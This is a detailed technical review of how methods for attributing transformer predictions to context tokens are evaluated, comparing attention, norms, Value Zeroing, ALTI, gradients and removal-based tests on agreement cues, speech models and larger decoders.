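There were 4,276 examples, half for fine-tuning and half for testing. The fine-tuning trained BERT only to choose between the right and the wrong word, to make it focus on whatever helps with that choice. With a mask token in the gap, BERT preferred the right word 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards. The paper repeated the test on RoBERTa and on ELECTRA, another encoder.

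For each layer, the paper took a measure's scores for the mask token and rescaled them to sum to 1. It then compared them with the cue word in two ways. If $S_j$ is the share that token $j$ receives and $\xi_j$ is 1 for the cue word and 0 for everything else, the dot product

$$S \cdot \xi = \sum_j S_j\, \xi_j$$

is the cue word's share of the total. Average precision uses only the order of the tokens:

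$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\, P_n$$

Here $P_n$ is the fraction of the top $n$ tokens that belong to the cue, and $R_n$ is the fraction of the cue's tokens that are among the top $n$. If the cue is a single token, average precision is 1 divided by its rank. Suppose the cue is "pictures" and it gets a share of 0.2. The dot product is 0.2 however the other tokens score, but average precision is 1 if no other token scores higher and 0.33 if two do.

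Raw attention did worse than random scores. Multiplying the weights by the length of the value vectors helped a lot, which fits the finding that BERT gives much of its attention to tokens with short value vectors. Adding the residual connection and the first normalization made the results worse again, to the point that BERT seemed hardly to use the cue words. GlobEnc and ALTI also did poorly on single layers, without rollout. Value Zeroing gave more weight to the cue than the other context-mixing scores did in every layer. It also did best in RoBERTa and ELECTRA, before and after fine-tuning.

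Including the residual connection hurts the results partly because of how they are scored. The connection carries only the target token's own vector, so including it changes the mask token's score for itself but not the norms of the context tokens. "Pictures" still scores higher than "Martha" by the same amount. But the mask token now gets most of the total, which lowers the cue's share, and if the mask token ranks first, a one-token cue can't have an average precision above 0.5. (Normalization, by contrast, can also change the order of the context tokens.) Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection out of its scores, so the fairest comparison is with plain norms, which also leave it out. Value Zeroing still did better than plain norms, so its lead doesn't depend on how the residual is treated.

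### Checking the scores against a probe

The paper also checked the scores against a probe that predicts from the mask token's vector whether the missing word is singular or plural. The reasoning is that if a layer brings in information from the cue word, the missing word's grammatical number should be easier to predict from the mask token's vector at that layer.

Instead of the probe's accuracy, the paper measured how far the vectors help to compress the labels. Imagine sending someone the label of every sentence. With two equally likely classes and no other help, each label takes one bit. If both sides have the vectors and train the same classifier on the labels already sent, later labels take fewer bits because the classifier predicts most of them. The total number of bits is the minimum description length, or MDL, and for $N$ sentences and $K$ classes

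$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\mathrm{MDL}}$$

A compression of 1 means the vectors don't help encode the labels, and 2 means they halve the number of bits needed. In fine-tuned BERT, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value Zeroing also showed the mask token depending more on cue words at these layers.

The paper then computed the rank correlation, across layers, between compression and the cue word's share under each measure.

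| Measure | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Norms | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Norms with residual | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Norms with residual and normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| ALTI, single layers | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| GlobEnc, single layers | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
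| Gradient × input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| DeepLift (a related gradient method) | −0.97 | −1.00 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because BERT has only twelve layers. With twelve points, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of about 0.59 or stronger, positive or negative, 5% of the time. The gap between 0.65 and 0.52 is too small to mean much. Including the residual in the norms changes only the mask token's score for itself, yet it lowers the correlation from 0.52 to −0.35, which is another reason for caution.

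A more basic problem is that compression, according to the paper, rises steadily from layer to layer, so ranking the layers by compression is the same as ranking them by depth. Any score that grew with depth would get a correlation of 1, whatever the reason. Compression also reflects everything the mask token has picked up so far, while a context-mixing score measures what it picks up in one layer. If BERT moved the number to the mask token in layer 4 and did nothing more, compression would stay high in layers 5 to 12, but a correct score for the cue word would be low there. A layer's score should therefore correlate with the increase in compression at that layer. The jumps at layers 4 and 9 are this better kind of evidence, but they cover only two layers.

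The strongly negative results for gradients have a similar explanation. At each layer, the gradient methods estimate how much the prediction depends on the vector at the cue word's position. Once the number information has moved to the gap, the prediction no longer depends on that vector, so a correct estimate should fall as compression rises. The paper concludes that gradient methods are unreliable for single layers. A safer conclusion is that they measure how much the later layers still depend on a position, rather than how much information the gap takes from it in the current layer.

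The paper acknowledges that a match with linguistic expectations shows plausibility but not necessarily faithfulness, and it adds a third test that compares the scores with the effect of blanking out words.

### Silent plurals in French speech

*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) applies the cue-word idea to speech recognition. In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a system that transcribes "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books") can't determine from the noun's sound whether to write the final "s". It has to rely on "les", which sounds different from the singular "le".

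The test set contains 1,000 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of read speech. In 720 of them, the cue is a determiner before a noun. In another 257, it is a pronoun before a verb, as in "ils ignorent" ("they don't know"). In the remaining 23, it is the subject phrase of a verb. All the models in the study had transcribed the cue and the target correctly in every recording.

Whisper is an encoder-decoder, while XLSR-53 and XLSR-1 have only an encoder and produce the transcription directly from its vectors. The cue is therefore available in two forms in Whisper, as sound in the encoder and as a word the decoder has just generated, but only as sound in the XLSR models.

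A token in a speech encoder is a short slice of sound, and the average word in these recordings covered 19 of them. To score whole words, Mohebbi and colleagues identified each word's slices with a program that matches a transcription to its recording. For Value Zeroing, they set the value vectors for all of the cue word's slices to zero at once and averaged the change over the target word's slices. For attention and norms, they averaged over all pairs of slices.

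In XLSR-53, the cue word contributed most to the target in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15, a pattern absent from a copy of the model with random weights. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, the cue's contribution was hardly larger than in a copy with random weights, apart from a slight rise in some of the last layers. In the decoder it was large, mainly through self-attention to the text already written. Value Zeroing and norms gave largely the same results, although Value Zeroing showed a stronger reliance on the cue in the decoder. Raw attention was nearly uniform and showed little.

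So the advantage of removing information over correcting attention was smaller here than on the English sentences. Someone who only wanted to know which part of a speech model handles agreement could have reached the same conclusion using norms from a single ordinary run.

Probes again gave partial support. In the XLSR models, a classifier could read the number most easily from the middle layers, notably layer 10. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, accuracy jumped at layer 20, where the cue's contribution also rose. The probe was uninformative for the decoders. Its accuracy was very high even in a copy with random weights, probably because the classifier was just recognizing the written word.

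The most convincing check removed the cue from the input and measured how far the model's confidence in the target word fell. Silencing the cue word in the recording greatly reduced confidence in the XLSR models but barely changed it in the Whisper models. In the Whisper models, replacing the written cue with an unknown token greatly reduced confidence even though the recording was intact. Doing both reduced it about as much as replacing the written cue alone, which suggests that the spoken cue was not serving as a backup.

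These results also show how the cue-word assumption can mislead. Value Zeroing and norms were right not to give the spoken cue a high score in the encoder. A researcher who expected a high score, because "les" is clearly audible and Whisper spells the target word correctly, would have wrongly marked these measures down. Accuracy shows that a model gets the information from somewhere, but when the information exists in two places, it doesn't show which one the model uses.

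### When several words give the answer away

Ordinary text often contains this kind of duplication. A biography of a man may include his first name, the word "actor" and several instances of "he" before the next "his", and any one of these would be enough to predict it. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, used Value Zeroing to study which of these cues a model relies on. Grammar doesn't determine which token should score highest here, so the study can't check Value Zeroing against a known answer, as the earlier tests did.

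The test used Wikipedia biographies with two to six gender cues, and the model had to predict the last pronoun. There were 287 texts for each number of cues, or 1,435 in all. The models were the base versions of BERT and GPT-2, before and after fine-tuning to choose the pronoun. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 86.6% to 97.8% for BERT and from 66.7% to 77.9% for GPT-2, which can't see the words after the gap. The analysis covers only texts where the model chose correctly.

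According to Value Zeroing, BERT drew mostly on the first cues from the middle layers upwards, and fine-tuning concentrated this reliance on the first one. In GPT-2, by contrast, the last cues contributed most, especially near the final layer, and the first contributed least. The pattern stayed the same when Amirzadeh and colleagues replaced the names at the start with "he" or "she", so it doesn't depend on the first cue being a name. For BERT, norms gave results consistent with Value Zeroing. Raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern in either model.

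To find out whether the models' predictions depended on the same cues, Amirzadeh and colleagues used value patching. They wrote a second version of each text with the opposite gender, so that "actor" became "actress" and "he" became "she", and stored the value vectors from that run. They then ran the original text again, replaced one token's value vectors in one layer with the stored ones, and measured

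$$p_t - p_t^{\neg j}$$

the fall in the probability of the correct pronoun. In BERT, the probability fell furthest when they patched the first cue. In GPT-2, later cues mattered more, except in texts with only two cues. There the two cues were a first and a last name, and a last name says little about gender.

When cues are redundant, value patching is more sensitive than Value Zeroing because it inserts evidence for the wrong answer, which the remaining cues have to outweigh. But the two tests aren't fully independent, because both change value vectors in one layer at a time and leave the attention weights unchanged. If a cue mainly affected where the model attends, both tests would miss it.

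The study also tested only one small encoder and one small decoder, which is too few to treat the contrast as a general difference between the two types. In GPT-2, the first token of a text usually serves as an attention sink, whatever the word is. These biographies typically open with the person's name, so the first cue is often in that position. That may explain why the first cue scored so low, but not why the last cue outscored those in the middle.

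### Decoders and larger models

Most of the evidence for Value Zeroing on cue words comes from encoders. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) tested other measures on decoders, using three sizes of GPT-2 (up to 1.5 billion parameters) and small versions of OPT and BLOOM. They also used BLiMP, but a decoder has to predict the later of two words from the earlier one. In "these children", for example, it predicts the target "children" from the cue "these", whereas BERT had to predict "these" from "children".

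Their own method, ALTI-Logit, corrects attention to account for the prediction. In each layer, it takes the vector that each position contributes to the last position and calculates how much that vector adds to the logit of the right word minus that of the wrong word. It then uses ALTI to trace those amounts back to the input tokens. In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to a word's logit. If the input word "upon" supplied half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, its contribution is $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$.

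ALTI-Logit ranked the cue words higher than gradient methods or input erasure did. Erasure deletes a word and measures how the preference for the right word changes. A simpler version of ALTI-Logit that skips the tracing also ranked the cue words higher than those methods did. Tracing helped most when the cue was far from the gap. In one example, the model had to choose between "has" and "have" after a long subject whose main noun was "report". ALTI-Logit picked out "report", while erasure and the gradient methods did not.

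This result favors correcting attention over removing information, at least when removal means deleting a word from the input. It doesn't count against Value Zeroing, which the study didn't test. It also doesn't prove that erasure was wrong, because an erasure score, like a blank-out score, depends on the words that remain.

In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) also use BLiMP sentences to test a measure. They multiply the length of a token's input embedding by the logit that the model's output layer would give the predicted word from that token's final vector, without reading attention or removing anything. They report that the measure's layer-by-layer results are competitive with those of methods designed for particular architectures. They also tested the measure on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by deleting tokens and measuring the effect on the model's classifications.

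No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared attention, norms and Value Zeroing on cue words in a decoder with billions of parameters. Recent work on agreement in such models has focused on other questions. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies the choice between singular and plural verbs in models of up to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. It uses the vector at the last token, which already encodes grammatical number, so it can't show which word that information came from.

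In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) break hidden vectors down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a short list of active features from a very large set. In Pythia-70M, a small decoder, they found features for plural nouns, plural subjects and an upcoming plural verb. Removing the plural features from the subject noun's vectors made the model produce singular verbs, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. This supports the idea that larger decoders also take the verb's number from the subject, but the paper doesn't compare measures of dependence.

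### Does an accurate model have to use the cue?

The cue-word tests assume that there is only one cue, that the gap takes information from it directly, and that this happens in the layer being examined. Studies of how BERT handles grammatical number have found exceptions to each assumption.

Some of the BLiMP sentences have more than one cue. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of subject-verb sentences because so many of them follow the pattern of "Most associations buy", where "most" already shows that the verb is plural. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* includes one of those two among its five sets. Its example "Many teenagers were helping ___" has the same problem, since "many" and "were" are both plural. If BERT predicted "themselves" because of "were", a faithful measure would give "teenagers" a low score and do badly on the test.

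Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, showed how much difference a second cue makes. They trained linear classifiers to find eight directions $b_j$ in BERT's vectors that separate singular from plural subjects. They then pushed a vector $h$ towards the opposite number:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} (h \cdot b_j)\, b_j$$

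Setting $\alpha = 1$ erases grammatical number along those directions, and setting $\alpha = 2$ reverses it. They report results mainly for $\alpha = 5$, which had the strongest effect. If BERT relies on these directions, it should start choosing "are" for singular subjects and "is" for plural ones.

In "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", only "author" shows that the missing verb should be singular. Changing the vector at "author" in any layer up to the sixth made BERT wrong almost every time. In "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular, and changing the vector at "author", alone or together with the one at "admires", had no effect. But across both kinds of sentence, BERT went from 91.7% right to 84.6% wrong when the vectors at every position in layer 8 were changed, so it had also stored the number at other positions.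 A measure that gave "author" a low score in the second sentence could well be right.

The direct route is also less important than assumed in the tests. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used attention knockout on BERT with sentences from Wikipedia. Stopping the gap from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10%, even over several layers. Stopping every token from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40%. Most of the number information therefore reached the gap through other words.

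This is a problem for any test that looks at one layer at a time. If the plural reaches the gap through "Martha", a correct measure for that layer will credit "Martha", and the cue-word test will count that as a mistake. The BLiMP sentences are short and simple, so BERT may use the direct route more often on them than on Wikipedia text, but nobody seems to have checked.

Lasri and colleagues also found that the effect of erasing number information depends on the layer. Erasing it at the subject reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the gap reduced accuracy only after layer 9. They place the transfer between layers 3 and 8. Hao and Linzen likewise found that, in the last layers, BERT uses only the vector at the verb's position. A high score for the cue word in layer 11 therefore doesn't show that a measure has found the source of the agreement. The score isn't necessarily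 wrong, since "pictures" may still be adding something about meaning. But only Value Zeroing's results in the lower and middle layers bear on agreement, so the fact that it favoured the cue in all twelve layers is weaker evidence than it seems.

A low score may be correct when the cue is singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that singular features had less effect on the verb than plural ones, and they suggest that Pythia-70M marks only the plural and treats the singular as the default. If BERT did something similar, it could predict "has" in "Kristen has fixed this chair" without any number information from "Kristen", because nothing in the sentence signals a plural. Removing that information would then change little, so "Kristen" would rightly get a low score. Replacing "Kristen" with a plural noun would still change the verb, so the prediction does depend on which word is there. The published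 averages combine singular and plural cues, so the size of this effect on the scores is unknown.

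## Tests that judge the measures by removing tokens

Cue-word tests only work on sentences with a known cue and on models that use it. In a more common test, researchers remove words from the input, record how much the prediction changes, and count a measure as good if it gives high scores to the words whose removal changed it most. This test works on any text, including sentences that the model gets wrong. Its weakness is that it uses one way of measuring dependence as the standard for all the others.

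### Comparing rankings with blank-out scores

The simplest version ranks the words of a sentence twice, once by the measure and once by the effect of blanking them out. Spearman's rank correlation then summarizes how well the rankings agree. If $d_j$ is the difference between word $j$'s two ranks and there are $n$ words with no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

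Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose blank-out ranks five words 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a measure ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 14, so the correlation is 0.3. The two rankings agree on the order of six of the ten pairs of words, compared with an average of five by chance.

Abnar and Zuidema used this test on their six-layer encoder, which predicts verb number from a classification token with 96% accuracy. On 2,000 test sentences, they compared the classification token's scores for the input tokens with the effects of blanking out each token and with gradients.

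| Compared with | Measure | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
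| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Raw attention in the first layer agreed with blank-out almost as well as rollout did in the last layer. This fits the view that attention weights are most trustworthy where each vector still represents one word. The blank-out correlations are averages, and individual sentences varied a lot, with standard deviations from 0.22 to 0.52.

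The first layer also shows how much a single token can affect the result. In that layer, rollout only halves the raw weights and adds 0.5 to the classification token's weight for itself. The order of all the other tokens stays the same, yet the correlation with blank-out drops from 0.69 for the raw weights to 0.32 for rollout. The drop must come from the change in the classification token's rank, so the comparison evidently includes that token's score for itself.

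*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes Abnar and Zuidema for comparing their methods only with raw attention and for not using benchmarks that assign relevance independently of the model. The first criticism is fair. The second is weaker, because independent labels, such as words that people marked as relevant, test whether scores are plausible, while a test of whether scores are faithful has to involve the model somehow.

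*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* ran a similar comparison on BERT, using its agreement sentences. It used rollout to combine each measure's scores across layers, except for gradients, which it calculated at the input.

| Rank correlation with blank-out | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient × input | 0.11 | 0.16 |
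| Norms with residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Norms with residual and normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Value Zeroing agreed best with blank-out, but its correlation of 0.31 was modest, about the same as in the five-word example. Its lead over plain norms was only 0.07 in pre-trained BERT but grew to 0.17 after fine-tuning.

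A measure can find the most important word and still have a low correlation with blank-out. If one word decides the answer, blanking out most of the others should have almost no effect, so their order is largely noise. A measure that always matched blank-out on the top word but ordered the rest at random would have an average correlation of $3/(n+1)$, or 0.3 for nine tokens. Value Zeroing's result could therefore mean that it reliably finds the most important word and little else, or that it is roughly right about many words. A rank correlation can't distinguish these, because it counts a swap between two irrelevant words as much as a swap between the top two.

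Rollout with raw attention reached 0.71 in one study and −0.10 in the other, although both used agreement between words and both compared it with blank-out. The most obvious difference is the models. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder for this one task, while much of BERT's attention goes to special tokens. In an example from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, attention-based scores concentrated on BERT's classification token, which had no role in the fine-tuning. A good result for a measure in one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

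### Removing the top words or keeping only them

Blanking out one word at a time misses redundancy, so many tests remove several words together. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, notes that most automatic tests of faithfulness erase the words that a method marked as important. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes the two scores that ERASER introduced. If $R$ is the set of words that a method selects, they are

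$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the selected words, and a good selection should make it large. Sufficiency is the fall after removing all the other words. A good selection should make it small, because the selected words should be enough for the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues' tests of ALTI follow the same two ideas, deleting the highest-scoring tokens or keeping only those.

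The two scores treat redundancy differently. In "Both pictures ___", a method might select only "pictures". That word alone shows that the subject is plural, so sufficiency is close to zero, which is good. But comprehensiveness is also close to zero, which is bad, because "both" still marks the plural after "pictures" is removed. To do well on both scores, a method has to select every word that carries the information.

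Anyone can calculate these scores for any set of words, so one can search directly for the set that scores best. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) does this with beam search, which builds a solution step by step, keeping only the most promising candidates. The resulting explanations did as well as or better than existing methods such as LIME in a series of evaluations, and the paper recommends them for practical use. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, this is the sensible approach. But then comparing attention, norms and gradients by these scores only measures how closely each one approximates the result of the search.

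The scores can also rise without any improvement in the selected words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added an algorithm to classifiers to inflate their scores. On ERASER's Evidence Inference dataset, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for words selected by attention, and from 0.05 to 0.65 for words selected at random. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy on the task, stayed at 58.2. A high comprehensiveness score can therefore reflect how a classifier handles incomplete texts, which differ from its usual input, rather than how well a method selected the words.

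### Subtracting one token's part of a prediction

Blank-out takes a run for every word, and the result depends on how the model reacts to the replacement token. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, avoid both problems in decoders by splitting the hidden vectors of a normal run. At each layer, they keep a separate vector $x_{i,k}$ for what input token $k$ has contributed to position $i$, plus a vector $b_i$ for the model's bias terms:

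$$x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} x_{i,k} + b_i$$

At the start, each position contains only its own token's vector. The calculation then follows the model's layers:

1. In attention, the parts from each input token move between positions according to the run's actual attention weights.
2. In normalization, every part is divided by the standard deviation of the complete vector, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' exact split.
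3. In the feed-forward block, a straight line replaces the activation function at each neuron. The line touches the function's curve at the neuron's actual input, so it gives the right output for this run.

The final normalization and matrix turn the parts into logits, which also add up to the model's actual logits $z_i$. To remove token $k$, Oh and Schuler subtract its logits $z_{i,k}$ before the softmax and compare the log probability of the next word $w$:

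$$\Delta \mathrm{LP} = \log_2 \mathrm{softmax}(z_i)_w - \log_2 \mathrm{softmax}(z_i - z_{i,k})_w$$

A score of 1 means the word is half as likely without token $k$'s part. The scores also work for words made of several tokens, because log probabilities add up along a sequence. The method needs only one run, although that run takes more compute than a normal one because the vectors are split.

The split is exact, but subtracting a token's part at the end isn't the same as running the model without the token, because the attention weights, the standard deviations and the slopes of the lines all come from a run that included it. As with integrated gradients, a token gets no credit for switching off a neuron. ΔLP removes information only at the last step, so it is closer to a correction of attention than to blank-out.

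Oh and Schuler compared ΔLP with attention in a version of OPT with about 125 million parameters. They used two collections of English text, which gave about 163 million and 26 million pairs of tokens. In both, ΔLP correlated only weakly with average attention. The correlation was highest in the first layer and lower in later layers, where the vectors already mix several words. Gradients correlated somewhat better with ΔLP, but still weakly. Gradients become very small when the model is almost certain of the next word, so they understate the importance of context for the easiest predictions.

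Across 162,882 predicted words, the best predictor of a high ΔLP was how often a word and the predicted word occur together, as "wedding" and "groom" do. Whether the words were grammatically related added less, and whether they referred to the same person or thing added very little.

| Type of relation | Match with highest ΔLP | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All grammatical relations | 56.2% | 29.2% |
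| Adjective and noun | 82.6% | 36.0% |
| Verb and direct object | 70.4% | 22.0% |
| Determiner and noun | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| All earlier mentions of the same thing | 38.2% | 28.7% |
| Earlier mentions, singular proper nouns | 61.2% | 23.2% |
| Earlier mentions, personal pronouns | 26.6% | 36.8% |

The baseline for grammar picks earlier words in the sentence at random, and the baseline for earlier mentions picks the most recent word of the same type. Adjectives and nouns often form common combinations, and names often reappear in the same form, which helps explain the high figures for both. Direct objects also matched well, but without strong word associations.

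These results suggest that a measure isn't necessarily wrong to give a word's grammatical partner a low score, since the model may have relied on a familiar word combination instead. But ΔLP explains the whole probability of a word, not the choice between two forms. Many words can make a pronoun more likely at a given position, while the earlier mention may matter mainly for choosing "she" over "he". The low figure for pronouns therefore doesn't show that OPT doesn't use earlier mentions to choose between them.

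### Training attention weights to predict removal

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take a position between reading attention and removing information. They accept that removal is the right test of influence, but they use attention weights to predict its results. Some heads attend to relevant words and others to apparently unrelated ones, so averaging all the heads buries the useful ones. Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head instead:

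$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell,h}\, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell,h}(s)$$

Here $\tau_s$ is the score of a piece of context $s$ (a token or a sentence). $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell,h}(s)$ is the attention $s$ receives from the generated text in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell,h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. Setting all the coefficients to the same value gives ordinary average attention.

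To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered each of 2,000 texts 32 times. Each time, they removed each context token with probability one half by stopping all heads in all layers from attending to it. They recorded how likely the model was to produce its original output, then adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as strongly as possible with that likelihood. The same coefficients then work for new texts without further removals.

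They tested the scores in two ways. The top-5 drop, much like comprehensiveness, is how much the output's log probability falls when the five highest-scoring pieces of context are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also covers the other pieces. It is the rank correlation, across many random removals, between the total score of the remaining pieces and the actual probability of the output.

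Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with its most direct competitor, a separate linear model for each new text, fitted to between 32 and 256 removals. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to summarize articles and answer questions, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to test which of its intermediate thoughts influenced its answers. AT2 did about as well as the separate models when those were fitted to a substantial number of removals. It consistently did better than gradients and average attention, including in Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was quite inaccurate. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from a general dataset as when learned from the task itself.

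| Method | Cost for each new text | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|
| AT2 | Less than half a run | About 64,000 runs |
| Separate linear model | At least 32 runs for similar accuracy | None |
| Gradients | At least one backward pass, more than eight times the cost of AT2 | None |

Training AT2 takes as much compute as explaining about 2,000 texts by direct removal at 32 runs per text. That is worthwhile for a company that explains thousands of answers a day, but not for a researcher who wants to understand 50 sentences.

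AT2 also inherits some of attention's limits. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't account for interactions between context tokens. They add that when a model considers both "cat" and "dog" likely, it may attend to words that support either, although it produces only one.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images, scoring image regions instead of words. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the average LDS was 0.40 for averaged attention, 0.64 for gradients and 0.72 for trained attention. Scoring the regions took 0.024 seconds per ten generated tokens with trained attention and 2.8 seconds with gradients.

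However, random scores had an LDS of 0.31 in the same test, when one would expect about zero. This is probably because the random scores were all positive, so their total grows with the number of regions left in the image, as does the probability of the original output. A method can therefore get a fair LDS if its total score only tracks the number of regions left, and averaged attention did only slightly better than that. Trained attention still has a large lead, including on the top-5 drop, where it had 1.00, compared with 0.29 for averaged attention and 0.10 for random scores.

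### How far these tests favour removal methods

Every comparison that uses removal as the standard is somewhat circular, and the problem is worse the more the measure and the test have in common. In the extreme case, blank-out scores would correlate perfectly with themselves, which wouldn't show that they measure dependence correctly.

AT2 is trained and tested in nearly the same way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues block attention to random sets of tokens for both, and they train AT2 to maximize a correlation much like the LDS. This gives AT2 an advantage on the test, which the separate linear models share. Good results on new texts show that AT2 predicts the effects of removal accurately and with little computation, but not that removal is the right measure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explicitly define influence as what removal would change. Someone who reads attention weights as a record of where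 each head took its information from can accept AT2's results and still reject that definition.

The overlap is also large when researchers rank tokens by how much they contribute to attention outputs and then test the ranking by zeroing value vectors, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did.

Value Zeroing and blank-out differ much more. Value Zeroing measures how far the target's vector turns in one layer with the attention weights fixed, while blank-out lets the weights change and measures the effect on the final prediction. Their definitions don't guarantee that they will agree, and their correlation is only 0.31. Value Zeroing's lead in that comparison is therefore evidence in its favour, though not strong evidence.

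The blank-out test can put Value Zeroing at a disadvantage. When "both" and "pictures" each give the gap information that the verb is plural, zeroing either word's value vectors can change the gap's vector, so both words may get substantial scores. Blanking out either word leaves the verb plural, so both may get a blank-out score near zero. Value Zeroing's scores would then count as errors, although the gap took information from both words.

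A method can also do well on these tests without removing anything, if it predicts the effects of removal. ALTI uses only a normal run, yet it did better than gradients in Ferrando and colleagues' deletion tests. In pre-trained BERT, plain norms agreed with blank-out better than gradient × input did. The circularity is a problem mainly when the test and the method share an error, for example if removing a token disrupts the model for reasons unrelated to the token's content.

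One way to reduce the problem is to judge the result by something other than the model's own probabilities. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with HotpotQA, whose questions each require information from two passages among several, most of them irrelevant. They kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they chose passages by average attention or by a separate linear model with 32 removals. Because the answers were judged against the dataset's correct answers, AT2 gained nothing from matching its own training target. But the test measures which passages are useful, and the model may have relied on others. If an irrelevant passage misled the model, a faithful measure should give it a high score, and keeping that passage would make the answer worse.

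## Whether removal measures dependence or causes damage

Removing a word can exaggerate or hide how much BERT's prediction depends on it, and objections to occlusion differ in which of these errors they predict. If removing "pictures" lowers the probability of "do", the prediction may have depended on "pictures", or BERT may simply predict poorly from damaged sentences. If removal has no effect, BERT may not have used the word, or another word or a later layer may have compensated for the loss.

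### Inputs unlike anything in training

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the first error can be. They tested ResNet-50, an image classifier that isn't a transformer, on images with a random 90% of the pixels replaced by the average colour. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new models on images damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels held enough information for most of the answers, so the original model must have failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on such images.

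Hooker and colleagues concluded that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. To test an importance measure, they therefore remove the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and test images, then train a new model.

Retraining a model after removing features measures what information the remaining data contain, not what the original model used. An example in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows the difference. It uses generated data with 16 features, only four of which are related to the answer. When the other 12 were removed first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. The paper counts this against the test without retraining, because the 12 features contain nothing about the answer. But all 16 features shared the same random noise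 in different proportions, and a least-squares model such as the paper's uses the 12 to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model therefore did depend on the 12 features, and removal without retraining detected this. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the retraining test has a persistent "blurriness bias".

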